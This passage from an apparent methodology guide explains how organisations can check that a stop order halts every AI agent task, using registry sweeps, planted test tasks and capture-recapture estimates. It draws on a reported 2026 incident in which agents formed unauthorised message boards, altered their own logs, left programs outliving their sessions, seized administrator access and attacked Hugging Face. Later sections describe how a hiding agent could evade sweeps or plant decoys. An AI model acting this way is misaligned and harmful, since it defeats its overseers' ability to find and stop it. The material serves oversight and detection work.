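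After a stop order, the invented firm only needs to know that something has contacted a model provider, not which model an agent is using. Logs on each machine can link that contact to a program. *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests an alert when a program looks up a model provider's address and then opens a command line. This alert runs continuously, so it can catch agents that start and finish between scans, if nobody has tampered with the logs.

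None of this works for the 150 listed tasks that run entirely on the outside provider's platform, because they may never contact the firm's machines. The provider's power meters wouldn't help, since its servers handle many customers at once. The firm needs the provider's record of requests under each of the firm's keys, including requests that failed after the firm cancelled the key. Before the drill, it should ask how long those records take to appear, because a usage page that updates once a day can show zero requests while an agent is still working.

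## Searching for running tasks that nobody listed

A task missing from the registry doesn't affect the known-stop fraction, whether or not the stop order reaches it. To find such tasks, testers run sweeps, which search records other than the registry. This table lists six sweeps in the order to run them, because each can turn up new places for the next to search. For example, a cloud bill may show a forgotten machine, and testers can then inspect its programs.

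| Sweep | What it finds | What it misses | Details to match with the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts and bills | Machines and services the firm pays for | Programs inside a machine, free services, accounts on an employee's own card | Account and machine |
| Process lists | Programs running on a machine at that moment | Scheduled jobs, short-lived programs, machines nobody knows about | Machine, process number and start time |
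| Model-server logs | Requests for output from the firm's models | Scripts that need no model, agents that use another company's models | Job identifier or key |
| Identity and credential logs | Logins, new accounts and new keys | Work that needs no login | Credential and time |
| Network records | Contact with other machines | Work inside one machine, traffic relayed through a permitted service | Machine, address and time |
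| Reports from outsiders | Effects on other people's systems | Anything that nobody outside noticed | Addresses, credentials and times that both sides recorded |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how such gaps arise. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a software store that OpenAI let them use, so their outside traffic came from a permitted server. Until early July, many jobs logged in to the store with the same credential, so a credential sweep might have revealed misuse of the store but not how many agents were involved. Unusual requests to the identity system triggered the alert of 19 July. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts and six pods (groups of programs) that agents had created.

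Outsiders can notice agent activity that the agents' owner has missed, but they usually can't tell how many agents are involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published four days before OpenAI recognised its own agents, attributes the incident to "an autonomous AI agent system". Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters. About 700 agents took part, but neither description indicates that number.

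The two companies connected their investigations through details that both had recorded. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. It had also found the address of OpenAI's software store and an outside storage account that the agents used.

### Counting each task once

One task can leave traces in several records. Suppose the invented investment firm's cloud bill lists a machine that is missing from the registry. The machine's process list shows an agent and a script that downloads share prices. Model-server logs show that a key was used from that machine to request output, and login records show that the same key was used to access the firm's accounts. Network records show one connection to the model server and another to a share-price website. The sweeps have found seven traces of two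 tasks, the agent and the script.

The testers can avoid double counting by making one entry for each program or scheduled job and attaching every other trace to the entry it came from. Matching traces by machine isn't enough, because the agent and the script run on the same one. It's better to match a connection to the process that opened it, using the process's number and start time. The start time is needed because operating systems reuse process numbers.

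Matching errors can make the count too high or too low. If ten agents share a key, testers who count keys will count one task instead of ten. If a task restarts between two sweeps, they may count it twice. A task that started after they copied the registry will look unlisted even if the firm listed it a minute later. Testers should compare each task they find with the registry as it stood when they found it.

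Some matches will remain uncertain, so the testers should report a range. Suppose that process lists show 30 unlisted agents and model-server logs show 25, of which 15 are certainly the same. If none of the other ten in the logs match, the two sources show 40 different agents. If all ten match, they show 30. The number of matches will also affect any estimate of how many tasks none of the sweeps found.

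### How investigators counted 1,200 agents

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for its July tests, so a tester would probably count them as listed tasks. But OpenAI did not know which of them had joined an unauthorised message board and gone on to attack Hugging Face. Finding out took much the same kind of search as looking for unlisted tasks.

The estimates of about 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They began on 29 July with about 80 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions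 of Hugging Face.

To check whether the set was complete, the investigators drew random messages from a copy of the board and looked for the agent that had written each one.

| Transcripts searched | Messages checked | Authors found |
|---|---|---|
| About 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) |
| The same 285, in a more detailed search by OpenAI | The same 15 | 6 (40%) |
| The same 285, with a larger sample drawn by OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | 25% |
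| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 99 (99%) |

Wijk and colleagues estimated that the 285 transcripts in the first selection contained only roughly 25–30% of the activity. OpenAI then searched for the board's address instead of signs of the break-in and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. Nearly every sampled message came from a transcript in the combined set of about 1,300.

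This rate of failed discovery was measured at a company searching its own records for agents it had started. It comes from one search in one incident, so it doesn't show what rate is typical at other firms. But the search would probably be harder for a firm looking for tasks it never recorded.

The checks are also uncertain. The 95% interval for 3 out of 15 is 4% to 48%, and the more detailed search doubled the result without adding any transcripts. For 99 out of 100, the interval starts at 94.6%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their set covers the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity, which is plausible but slightly more than that sample alone can establish.

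The search used about $400,000 worth of model output over six days, mostly on AI agents reading transcripts that were too long for people to read. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, including leaving a lot of data out of a draft chart. Testers who use AI to run a sweep should check how often it misses things.

A sweep of running programs could not have produced the figure of 1,200. A large share of the agents stopped together at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. A list of running agents made a day later would have been far shorter. The figure also covers only the main board between 8 and 13 July, so it leaves out agents that used only other channels and all activity in May and June.

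### Ten weeks from the first message to recognition

Time to discovery runs from the start of a search until somebody identifies the task. For activity that began before anyone was searching, testers can report its age at discovery instead. At OpenAI, agents left the first message on an earlier board on 12 May, and the age depends on what counts as discovery:

- About two weeks later, an internal team saw an agent using the board.
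- After 46 days, responders who were investigating a network alert found that agents were using the software store as a message board.
- After 54 days, responders found signs that agents had taken over the store, and took it offline.
- After 69 days, OpenAI found evidence connecting its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, when staff took the store offline, the leaders responsible for incident response still had not grasped that the board existed or why it mattered. For each find, a tester should therefore record both when a trace first reached a person and when somebody recognised what it was. If the gap between them is long, better search tools won't help much.

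Taking the store offline removed the first board. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store into service on 6 July and resumed its tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had set up at least two new boards. The agent that founded the main one didn't know about the other. Within six hours of the main board's first message, 76 agents had posted there. The new boards used other features of the store, so a search for the old kind of message would probably have found nothing.

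The moderator of a German programming wiki had a similar problem in June, the month after agents began using it as a message board. Business Today reports that for several days the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while agents created about 400. The agents also made backup pages once they noticed the deletions. The number of pages deleted would have been a poor measure of progress, since the board was growing by about 300 pages a day. After removing anything it finds, a firm needs to search again, including for replacements that work differently.

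### When agents can alter the records

Agents tampered with at least 96 of the transcripts behind the count, or about 7%, by making the log show a false command or result. The true number is probably higher, because the search for tampering missed known cases, including one by the agent that founded the main board. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two reports may describe different logs. But the investigators found false output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, so an organisation's main logs may not be safe.

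A false command leaves the agent's transcript in place, so this tampering would barely change a count of agents, but it could change a count of what those agents started. If the invented firm counted sub-agents by reading the logs of the agents that launched them, one false entry could hide a running task. The firm should count sub-agents from a record that agents can't write to, such as a process list that a separate account collects from outside the agent's environment, and compare that count with the logs.

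Transcripts were also incomplete. When an agent's container (the isolated environment it runs in) reset, the agent's recent history disappeared from its transcript. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board, and some transcripts also end early. One sampled message came from an agent's background program about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. The agent was probably still running, but the program may have outlived it. Either way, a tester who assumed that all work stopped when the transcript ended would have been wrong. Some agents also deliberately left programs running to report to the board after their own runs ended.

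The board was open to editing. On 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board's contents, agents gained administrator access to the system that ran it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and never saw one succeed, but they had no transcripts from the takeover. Any deleted messages would make a count too low, though names that agents invented could make it too high. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that agents posted on the German wiki under 3,700 names they had given themselves. An agent can use several names or share one with other agents, so the number of names doesn't show how many agents there were.

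### When a search stops finding anything

Unlisted tasks as a share of all tasks found is a simple measure of how incomplete the registry is, but it depends heavily on when testers run the sweep. Suppose a sweep of ten machines before the stop order finds 190 listed tasks and 10 unlisted ones, an unlisted share of 5%. An hour after the order, the same sweep finds one listed task and nine unlisted ones, and the share is 90%. The share rose because the stop order removed most of the listed tasks, even though the registry is no worse. Testers should give both counts and say when they ran the sweep.

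Yield is the number of new unlisted tasks found per additional hour of search. Suppose a search of process lists finds 24 in the first hour, 8 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. This falling yield may suggest that hardly any are left.

That conclusion holds only for tasks that this method can find. Let *K* be the number of unlisted tasks within reach of the method, and suppose it finds each of them at a constant rate *r* per hour. After *t* hours of searching, the expected yield is

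*K* × *r* × e^(−*rt*)

The formula doesn't include the number of tasks that the search can't reach. In the example, *K* is 36 and the search finds two-thirds of the remaining reachable tasks each hour. The yield would fall in the same way whether 4 or 400 scheduled jobs were out of reach.

A new search method can turn up more activity, as it did in the search for OpenAI's agents on public websites. Researchers found the agents' activity on a German wiki in late August, about three months after it began, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Their report covered more than 15,000 edits. Within a few hours of its release, another researcher was sharing sites that it did not mention, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He had given the published data to his own AI agent and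 told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere.

*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes more agent activity, including some from before and after the period that the first report covered. Some of the evidence came from a university's public traffic statistics, which showed agents requesting one news page tens of thousands of times. By 10 September, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found unapproved edits by agents that it believes were OpenAI's.

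These finds are tentative. Axios notes that most of the sites the volunteers listed had only a handful of posts, much of the activity was unconfirmed, and nobody had traced most of the sites to a company. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents used wiki sites as message boards, but that doesn't confirm every site on the volunteers' list.

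Still, when a method finds fewer new tasks, testers should change methods rather than stop searching. At the invented firm, testers who find nothing new after an hour of searching process lists should move on to the job schedules and the credential logs. If they find almost nothing there either, they have better evidence that few tasks remain, although all the methods may miss the same tasks.

### Planting tasks to test the search

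Testers can measure what share of the unlisted tasks the sweeps find by planting harmless tasks and counting how many the search team finds. Yield doesn't measure this share.

At the invented firm, a small group outside the search team plants 40 tasks that do trivial work, such as asking a model to sort made-up invoices. Each task has a small spending limit, a credential that opens only a test account, and a date on which it stops automatically. None can start other tasks, and no other agent can read their files or use their credentials.

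The planted tasks should vary as much as the tasks the firm is worried about. Some might run all day on the firm's own servers, while others run once a week or are hosted in an old cloud account. They could also include scheduled agents on the outside provider's platform and scripts that don't use a model.

The search team shouldn't know how many planted tasks there are, or where they are. The group planting the tasks gives them ordinary names and starts them from several staff accounts over a few weeks, because forty programs that started on the same afternoon with "test" in their names would be easy to find. The group also keeps a sealed list of the tasks, which one senior security responder can consult so that nobody shuts down a department in response to a planted task.

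The sweeps should run before the stop order, which might otherwise end some of the planted tasks before they are found. The search team also has to keep its finds from the people who give the order, because adding them to the registry would extend the order to tasks it would normally have missed. After the order goes out, the group can check separately how many of the 40 planted tasks the order stopped. The group also subtracts the planted tasks from the count of unlisted tasks found.

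The invented firm's sweeps find 32 of the 40 planted tasks, a detection rate of 80%. The 95% interval runs from about 64% to 91%. The sweeps would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 32 or more if the true rate were 64%, and the same chance of finding 32 or fewer if it were 91%. The firm would need to plant roughly 250 tasks to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side of 80%. The calculation assumes that the sweeps find each task independently, so planting many on one machine would make the result less certain than it looks.

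A bigger problem is that planted tasks may be easier to find than real ones. Suppose the invented firm's results break down like this:

| Kind of planted task | Planted | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs running on known machines | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| Scheduled jobs and agents in forgotten accounts | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All | 40 | 32 | 80% |

Suppose that 100 real unlisted tasks exist, of which 20 are programs on known machines and 80 are scheduled jobs or agents in forgotten accounts. At the same rates, the sweeps would find about 19 of the 20 and 24 of the 80. Their true detection rate would be 43%, far below the interval of 64% to 91%. The interval accounts for chance in the search, but not for the error from planting a mix of tasks that doesn't match the real one.

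This bias is likely in practice. Real tasks often go unlisted because somebody started them in an unusual way, while the people planting tasks tend to use the methods they know. Agents that try to avoid detection, as those on the German wiki discussed doing, would be even harder to find. The firm should report the detection rate for each kind of task and plant more of the difficult ones. With only ten difficult tasks, the confidence interval for the 30% detection rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

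Planted tasks can also test commercial products that search for AI systems. ServiceNow, a business software company, sells one called AI Control Tower. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, reports that it automatically discovers and catalogues every AI asset in a company, including those on other companies' platforms, but gives no detection rate. Before relying on the catalogue, a buyer could plant tasks on several of those platforms and measure the share that the product finds.

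Once the results are in, the group removes all 40 tasks, including the 8 that the sweeps missed. It checks each against the same four conditions as any other stopped task, because a forgotten schedule or credential could cause trouble later, as the stolen signing key left in OpenAI's software store did. If the group can't account for one of its tasks, the firm has a new unlisted task to find before the test can end.

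## Estimating the tasks that every search missed

Even a careful search can miss unlisted tasks, but testers can estimate how many by comparing the results of two searches. The more the results overlap, the fewer tasks both searches probably missed. Biologists call this method capture-recapture, because they catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many in a new catch are marked.

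### The estimate from two sweeps

The invented investment firm runs one sweep of process lists and one of credential logs, both covering the minute before the stop order. After the testers remove listed and planted tasks, 60 tasks remain from the process sweep and 50 from the credential sweep. Both sweeps found 30 of the same tasks, so together they found 80 different ones.

| | In the credential sweep | Not in the credential sweep |
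|---|---|---|
| In the process sweep | 30 | 30 |
| Not in the process sweep | 20 | Unknown |

The process sweep found 30 of the 50 tasks in the credential sweep, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all unlisted tasks, and it found 60 of them, the total must be 100. In general, if the sweeps find *n*₁ and *n*₂ tasks with *m* in common, the total *N* follows from

*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

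This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which Zander, Andrew and Armitage (2017), in *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation*, derive in the same way for internet addresses. It tends to be slightly too high when the counts are small, and it gives no answer if the sweeps have nothing in common. Chapman's correction largely solves both problems by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

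(61 × 51) / 31 − 1 = 99.4

The firm therefore estimates that about 99 unlisted tasks were running, including 19 that neither sweep found. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015), which applies the method to the bibliographies of literature reviews, gives the standard deviation as

σ = √[(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))]

Here σ is 7.8, so the 95% interval is about 84 to 115. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks each sweep found, but not for errors in the method's assumptions.

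Planted tasks provide another estimate. Software testers call this method error seeding. They plant faults, and if a search finds 80% of them, they assume it also found 80% of the real ones. The firm's two sweeps together found 32 of the 40 planted tasks and 80 real tasks, so the estimated total of real tasks is 80 / 0.8 = 100. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 64% to 91%, which gives a total between about 88 and 125.

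Hard-to-find tasks can make both estimates, 99 and 100, too low, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate. The sweeps found 97% of the planted programs on known machines, but only 30% of the planted scheduled jobs and agents in forgotten accounts. Suppose 60 of the 80 real tasks found are of the easier kind and 20 are of the harder kind. Dividing each number by its detection rate gives 62 easy tasks and 67 hard ones, or 129 in all. Because only ten hard tasks were planted, the number of hard tasks could be anywhere from about 30 to about 300.

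### How AI tasks break the assumptions

Zander and colleagues list four common assumptions of capture-recapture, and AI tasks can break all of them. The first is that the population stays the same. Tasks start and stop constantly, so both of the invented firm's sweeps cover the same minute. If the credential sweep had covered a minute an hour later, new tasks would have replaced some of the old ones. If that had cut the overlap from 30 to 20, the estimate would have risen from 99 to 147, even if the number of running tasks had stayed the same. Testers can search logs for a past minute, but they have to save process lists during that minute.

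The method also assumes that testers match tasks correctly. If they missed five real matches, they would count 25 tasks in common and estimate a total of 119. If they made five false matches, they would count 35 and estimate 85. Five matching errors in either direction can therefore shift the estimate about as much as the chance variation that the 95% interval covers.

Another assumption is that every task is equally likely to be found. Suppose 200 unlisted tasks are running, half of them easy to find and half hard, and two independent sweeps each find 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each sweep will find about 100 tasks, with about 82 in common (81 easy and 1 hard). The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is then 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122, which is far too low.

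Separate estimates for each kind of task would give the right answer, 100 easy and 100 hard. But the estimate for the hard tasks depends on a single match, and if there had been two matches by chance, it would have been 50. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this approach, requiring two lists to be independent only among members with the same measured characteristics. For tasks, these could include the type of machine and the account that started them. The method can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded.

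Finally, the sweeps have to be independent, meaning that a task found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Two sweeps often share blind spots, such as a forgotten cloud account where the firm may have neither process lists nor credential logs to search. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this kind of positive dependence is common in public health and demography, and that it makes the two-list estimate too low. Dependence can also be negative. If the process sweep mostly finds long-running programs and the credential sweep mostly finds short ones that log in often, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

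Testers can calculate how much dependence between the sweeps would change the estimate. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The credential sweep found 30 of the 60 tasks that the process sweep found, so its odds of finding one of those tasks were 1. It also found 20 of the tasks that the process sweep missed, but missed an unknown number, *x*, so its odds of finding one of those were 20/*x*. If the sweeps are independent, the odds are equal, so *x* is 20 and the total is 100. If being found by one sweep triples the odds of being found by the other, 20/*x* must be one-third, so *x* is 60 and the total is 140.

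| Odds ratio between the sweeps | Tasks that neither found | Total unlisted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 (independent) | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 60 | 140 |
| 10 | 200 | 280 |

The sweeps' results fit every row of this table equally well. Planted tasks can help the firm choose between the rows, because the testers know about the ones that neither sweep found. Suppose both sweeps found 12 of the 40 planted tasks, the process sweep alone found another 12, the credential sweep alone found 8, and neither found the remaining 8. The odds ratio is (12 × 8) / (12 × 8), or 1, which supports independence. But with so few planted tasks, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.3 to 3.5, so the firm can't rule out a total of 140. The comparison also assumes that real tasks behave like planted ones.

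### Using three or more lists

A third sweep lets testers check for some kinds of dependence. Suppose the firm also searches its network records for the same minute and finds 50 unlisted tasks, 10 of them new. It has now found 90 different tasks.

| Found by | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All three sweeps | 20 |
| Process and credential sweeps only | 10 |
| Process and network sweeps only | 12 |
| Credential and network sweeps only | 8 |
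| Process sweep only | 18 |
| Credential sweep only | 12 |
| Network sweep only | 10 |

Each pair of sweeps now gives a Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The process and credential sweeps still give 100 tasks, the process and network sweeps give 94, and the credential and network sweeps give 89. The last estimate is lower than the 90 tasks already found, which suggests that the sweeps overlap more than independent ones would.

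Statisticians often estimate the number of missed tasks with a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of each expected count is a sum of terms. These are a constant, one term for each sweep, and further terms for sweeps that overlap more or less than chance would predict. With three sweeps there are eight terms but only seven observed counts, so statisticians usually drop the term for all three sweeps together. This assumes that the odds ratio between any two sweeps is the same among tasks the third sweep found as among tasks it missed.

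Among tasks that the network sweep found, the odds ratio between the process and credential sweeps is (20 × 10) / (12 × 8), or about 2.1. Among the other tasks it is (10 × *x*) / (18 × 12), where *x* is the number of tasks that every sweep missed. Setting the two ratios equal gives *x* = 45 and a total of 135 tasks. This estimate allows for some dependence between sweeps, but its 95% interval is very wide, roughly 100 to 300.

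Another option is a latent class model, which assumes that tasks fall into a few hidden classes, each with its own chances of being found. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that such a model can determine the total only if there are at least twice as many lists (here, sweeps) as classes. Even two classes, such as easy-to-find and hard-to-find tasks, would therefore need at least four sweeps.

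They mainly argue that every capture-recapture estimate depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data, and that models that fit the data equally well can give very different totals. They reanalyse four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, which together contain 4,400 people. Assuming that two of the lists are independent gives an estimated total of 9,691 (95% interval 8,074 to 11,308). The four-list version of the log-linear assumption instead gives 16,941 (5,304 to 28,579).

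Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the two groups that compiled those lists interviewed refugees in similar places and made no obvious effort to seek or avoid each other's witnesses. The four-list assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, which are hard to connect to anything an interviewer did. They conclude that researchers should not publish an estimate if they can't justify its assumption for the data at hand. That seems right for shutdown tests too, although a firm without an estimate should still report how many unlisted tasks it found. Each added sweep makes the standard assumption harder to explain, so a firm would often do better to design two sweeps that it has good reason to think are independent.

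### Counting repeat sightings

Some methods base the estimate on how often each task turns up. Suppose the firm takes 50 one-second samples of activity during the same minute and sees 80 unlisted tasks a total of 240 times. It sees 24 of the tasks once, 16 twice, and the rest more often.

Chao's lower bound uses only the number seen exactly once, *f*₁, and exactly twice, *f*₂. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020) analyses the formula and its errors:

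missing tasks ≥ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 24² / (2 × 16) = 18

The total is therefore at least about 98. If a task turns up at random, λ times on average, its chances of turning up zero, one or two times are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and (λ²/2)e^(−λ). The square of the second expression, divided by twice the third, equals the first. The formula therefore gives the expected number of missing tasks if every task has the same λ. If λ varies between tasks, the expected number is higher, so the formula gives a lower bound.

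The bound is an estimate, so chance can push it above the true value. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns that it severely underestimates populations whose members vary widely in how often they turn up, and proposes using more of the counts. Tasks at a firm probably vary this widely, since an agent may contact a model every second and a scheduled job once a week. The samples also have to be reasonably independent, which is doubtful if a task stays active for several seconds at a time.

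The more modest Good-Turing estimate divides the number of tasks seen once by the total number of sightings to estimate the chance that the next sighting will be of a new task. Here that is 24/240, or 10%. The other 90% is the sample coverage. *STADS* (2018) uses this method to measure the progress of automated software testing without estimating how many kinds of behaviour exist in total. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if testing has exposed no errors so far, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one.

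Sample coverage of 90% means that the tasks already found would account for about 90% of further sightings, not that 90% of the tasks have been found. The remaining 10% could come from 20 fairly active tasks or 2,000 that are rarely active. Good-Turing is useful for deciding whether to keep sampling by the same method, but it can't replace an estimate of the total number of tasks.

### What the missing tasks do to halt completeness

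An hour after the stop order, 1,998 of the firm's 2,000 listed tasks had stopped. The testers also check the 80 unlisted tasks from the two original sweeps and find that 44 have stopped. They have therefore confirmed 2,042 stops. If 99 unlisted tasks were running, the total in scope is 2,099, and the stopped share depends on what happened to the 19 that nobody found:

- If none of the 19 stopped, halt completeness is 2,042 / 2,099, or 97.3%.
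- If all 19 stopped, it is 2,061 / 2,099, or 98.2%.

The same calculation for other totals gives wider ranges.

| Unlisted tasks running | Found by neither sweep | Halt completeness | Share of unlisted tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (independent sweeps) | 19 | 97.3% to 98.2% | 44% to 64% |
| 115 (top of the 95% interval) | 35 | 96.5% to 98.2% | 38% to 69% |
| 140 (odds ratio of 3) | 60 | 95.4% to 98.2% | 31% to 74% |

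The firm should report the last column as well as halt completeness. The 2,000 listed tasks dominate the overall figure, so a reader who sees only "97.3% to 98.2%" could miss that the stop order may have failed on more than half of the unlisted tasks. The number of tasks still running after the stop order is also useful. It is between 38 and 57 if there were 99 unlisted tasks, and up to 98 if there were 140.

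The missing tasks probably stopped less often than the tasks the sweeps found, 55% of which stopped, because whatever hides a task from a sweep may also keep the stop order from reaching it. The testers can look for signs of this in their own results. Suppose 21 of the 30 tasks that both sweeps found stopped (70%), but just 23 of the 50 that only one sweep found did (46%). Tasks that neither sweep found might then have stopped even less often, so the lower end of the range is more plausible than the upper end.

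### Tasks that no sweep can find

Suppose the firm also has 500 scheduled jobs that run once a week without logging in to anything, and none appears in a process list or a credential log during the minute that the sweeps cover. The sweeps would still find 60 and 50 tasks with 30 in common, and the estimate would still be 99. Any method that uses only what the sweeps found would also miss these jobs, because the results would be identical with 5,000 of them or none. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, the number missing could be any non-negative integer.

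Zander and colleagues therefore leave "unobservable" internet addresses out of their estimate, such as that of a firewalled printer that never contacts the outside world. The invented firm should likewise describe its 99 as an estimate of the unlisted tasks that its sweeps could have found. More sweeps of the same kind would narrow the interval around 99 but reveal nothing about tasks that such sweeps cannot find. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) makes the similar point that nobody can determine the total from lists that are "irreparably dependent".

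Deliberate hiding is the worst case because an agent that knows how the sweeps work can avoid all of them, and can change its behaviour when the firm adds another. Sweeps miss forgotten tasks for different reasons, so a new kind of sweep will probably catch some of them.

An agent could also lower the estimate of missed tasks by starting tasks that are easy to find. Suppose it starts 30 unlisted decoys that both sweeps find. The sweeps now find 90 and 80 tasks, with 60 in common, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 120. Since the testers have found 110 tasks, they would estimate that 10 are missing instead of 20, even though the number of hidden tasks has not changed.

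Hidden agents still take up memory, which limits how many the searches could have missed. Suppose the firm measures the memory in use on its own servers and can't explain 100 gigabytes of it. The coding agents that Zheng and colleagues measured took up about 185 megabytes each, so at most about 540 hidden agents of that size could fit in the unexplained memory. This limit is high, and it doesn't cover smaller programs or work at an outside provider. It also depends on a memory reading that the agents can't falsify. But unlike the capture-recapture estimate, it doesn't require the hidden agents to resemble the ones already found.

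The firm can also calculate how wrong its assumptions would have to be to change its conclusion. Suppose it set a pass mark of 95% for halt completeness before the test. Assuming that every unseen task kept running, the firm would fail if there were more than 149 of them. That would take either an odds ratio of about 3.5 between the sweeps, which is roughly the highest value consistent with the planted tasks, or at least 51 invisible tasks in addition to the estimated 99. A reader shouldn't accept the pass if they think either possibility is likely.

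To give a probability, the firm needs a prior distribution, which states how likely it considered each number of invisible tasks before seeing the results. For example, it might believe, based on earlier drills, that there is a 90% chance that no more than 50 invisible tasks were running. Taking the 99 as given, there would be at least a 90% chance that halt completeness was 95% or more. The sweeps can't correct this belief if it's wrong, so the firm should publish the prior and explain where it came from.

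In the Kosovo analysis, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues based their prior on two earlier studies, which had estimated 12,000 and 8,000 deaths, but deliberately made it much vaguer than those studies. Assuming that two lists were independent, they estimated 9,359 deaths, and changing the prior made little difference. Under the four-list assumption they estimated 14,071, and the choice of prior mattered considerably more. The data provide no information about tasks that no sweep can find, so any estimate of their number comes entirely from the prior.

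### How the estimates have performed elsewhere

Software inspection is probably the closest comparison, because several people search the same document for faults and each produces a list. Researchers introduced capture-recapture to the field in 1992, according to a review of the first ten years. Its estimates have often been too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. A firm with two sweeps could therefore seriously underestimate how many tasks it missed.

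In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates, which they attribute to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. They improved the estimates with a filtering technique and a correction factor based on experience. A firm that runs regular drills could develop a similar factor if it records the tasks it discovers later. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found that most evaluations recommended a model in which some faults are easier to find than others, and that there was a lack of practical experience with the method.

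Botnets, networks of computers that criminals control remotely, are a closer comparison for deliberately hidden tasks. If a botnet has no central controller, researchers can count its machines by crawling it, which means asking each known machine for the addresses of others, or by placing a sensor in the network to record which machines make contact. Crawling can give a figure a hundred times too low, partly because machines behind firewalls don't answer. Two crawls could miss the same machines, so they could agree almost perfectly even if both missed nearly all of the botnet.

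Matching also causes errors. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) explains that several infected machines can share one internet address, which makes the count too low, while a machine whose address changes is counted more than once. Botnet researchers also distinguish the machines ever infected from those online at the same time. A shutdown tester who searches a month of logs could similarly mistake the number of tasks that ran that month for the number running when the shutdown order went out.

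Internet addresses are the most encouraging case. Zander and colleagues combined nine sources, including website logs and responses to a test message, or ping, sent to every allocated address. At the end of 2014, 542 million addresses had answered pings and 842 million appeared in at least one source. A log-linear model estimated the total, including addresses missing from every source, at 1.17 billion, and a latent class model estimated it at 1.24 billion. For seven networks, operators supplied either the true figures or their peak use, and the log-linear estimates were up to ten times closer to those numbers than the observed counts were.

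Richter, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2016) provide an outside check in *Beyond Counting*. They counted 1.2 billion different addresses during 2015 in the logs of a company that delivers web content, and said this agreed with recent estimates. In October 2015, pings missed over 40% of the 950 million addresses active in the logs.

The two totals match well, but this isn't proof, because they cover different periods and Richter and colleagues' logs mostly leave out servers and routers. Zander and colleagues think their estimate is probably too low. It also varied with the choice of sources, with a standard deviation of about 110 million addresses when they left out one source at a time. They had far better data than a shutdown tester will have, with hundreds of millions of addresses and nine sources. They judged that no two sources alone would have been enough, because most pairs were positively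 correlated.

The US census has used a two-list check for decades. After the count, the Census Bureau surveys a sample of households and matches the people it finds to census records. To keep the two lists independent, it runs the survey separately and compiles the addresses anew. The Bureau's *Detailed Coverage Estimates for the 2020 Census Released Today* (2022) reports a net undercount of 782,000 people, or 0.24%. The standard error was 821,000, so the true net error could have been zero.

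That net error is small because much larger errors nearly cancelled out. PRB's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census* explains that the census missed 18.8 million people but included about 18 million records that were duplicates, otherwise wrong, or added by the Bureau for households that hadn't responded. Similarly, a task registry that contained 100 out-of-date entries and lacked 100 running tasks would have the correct total.

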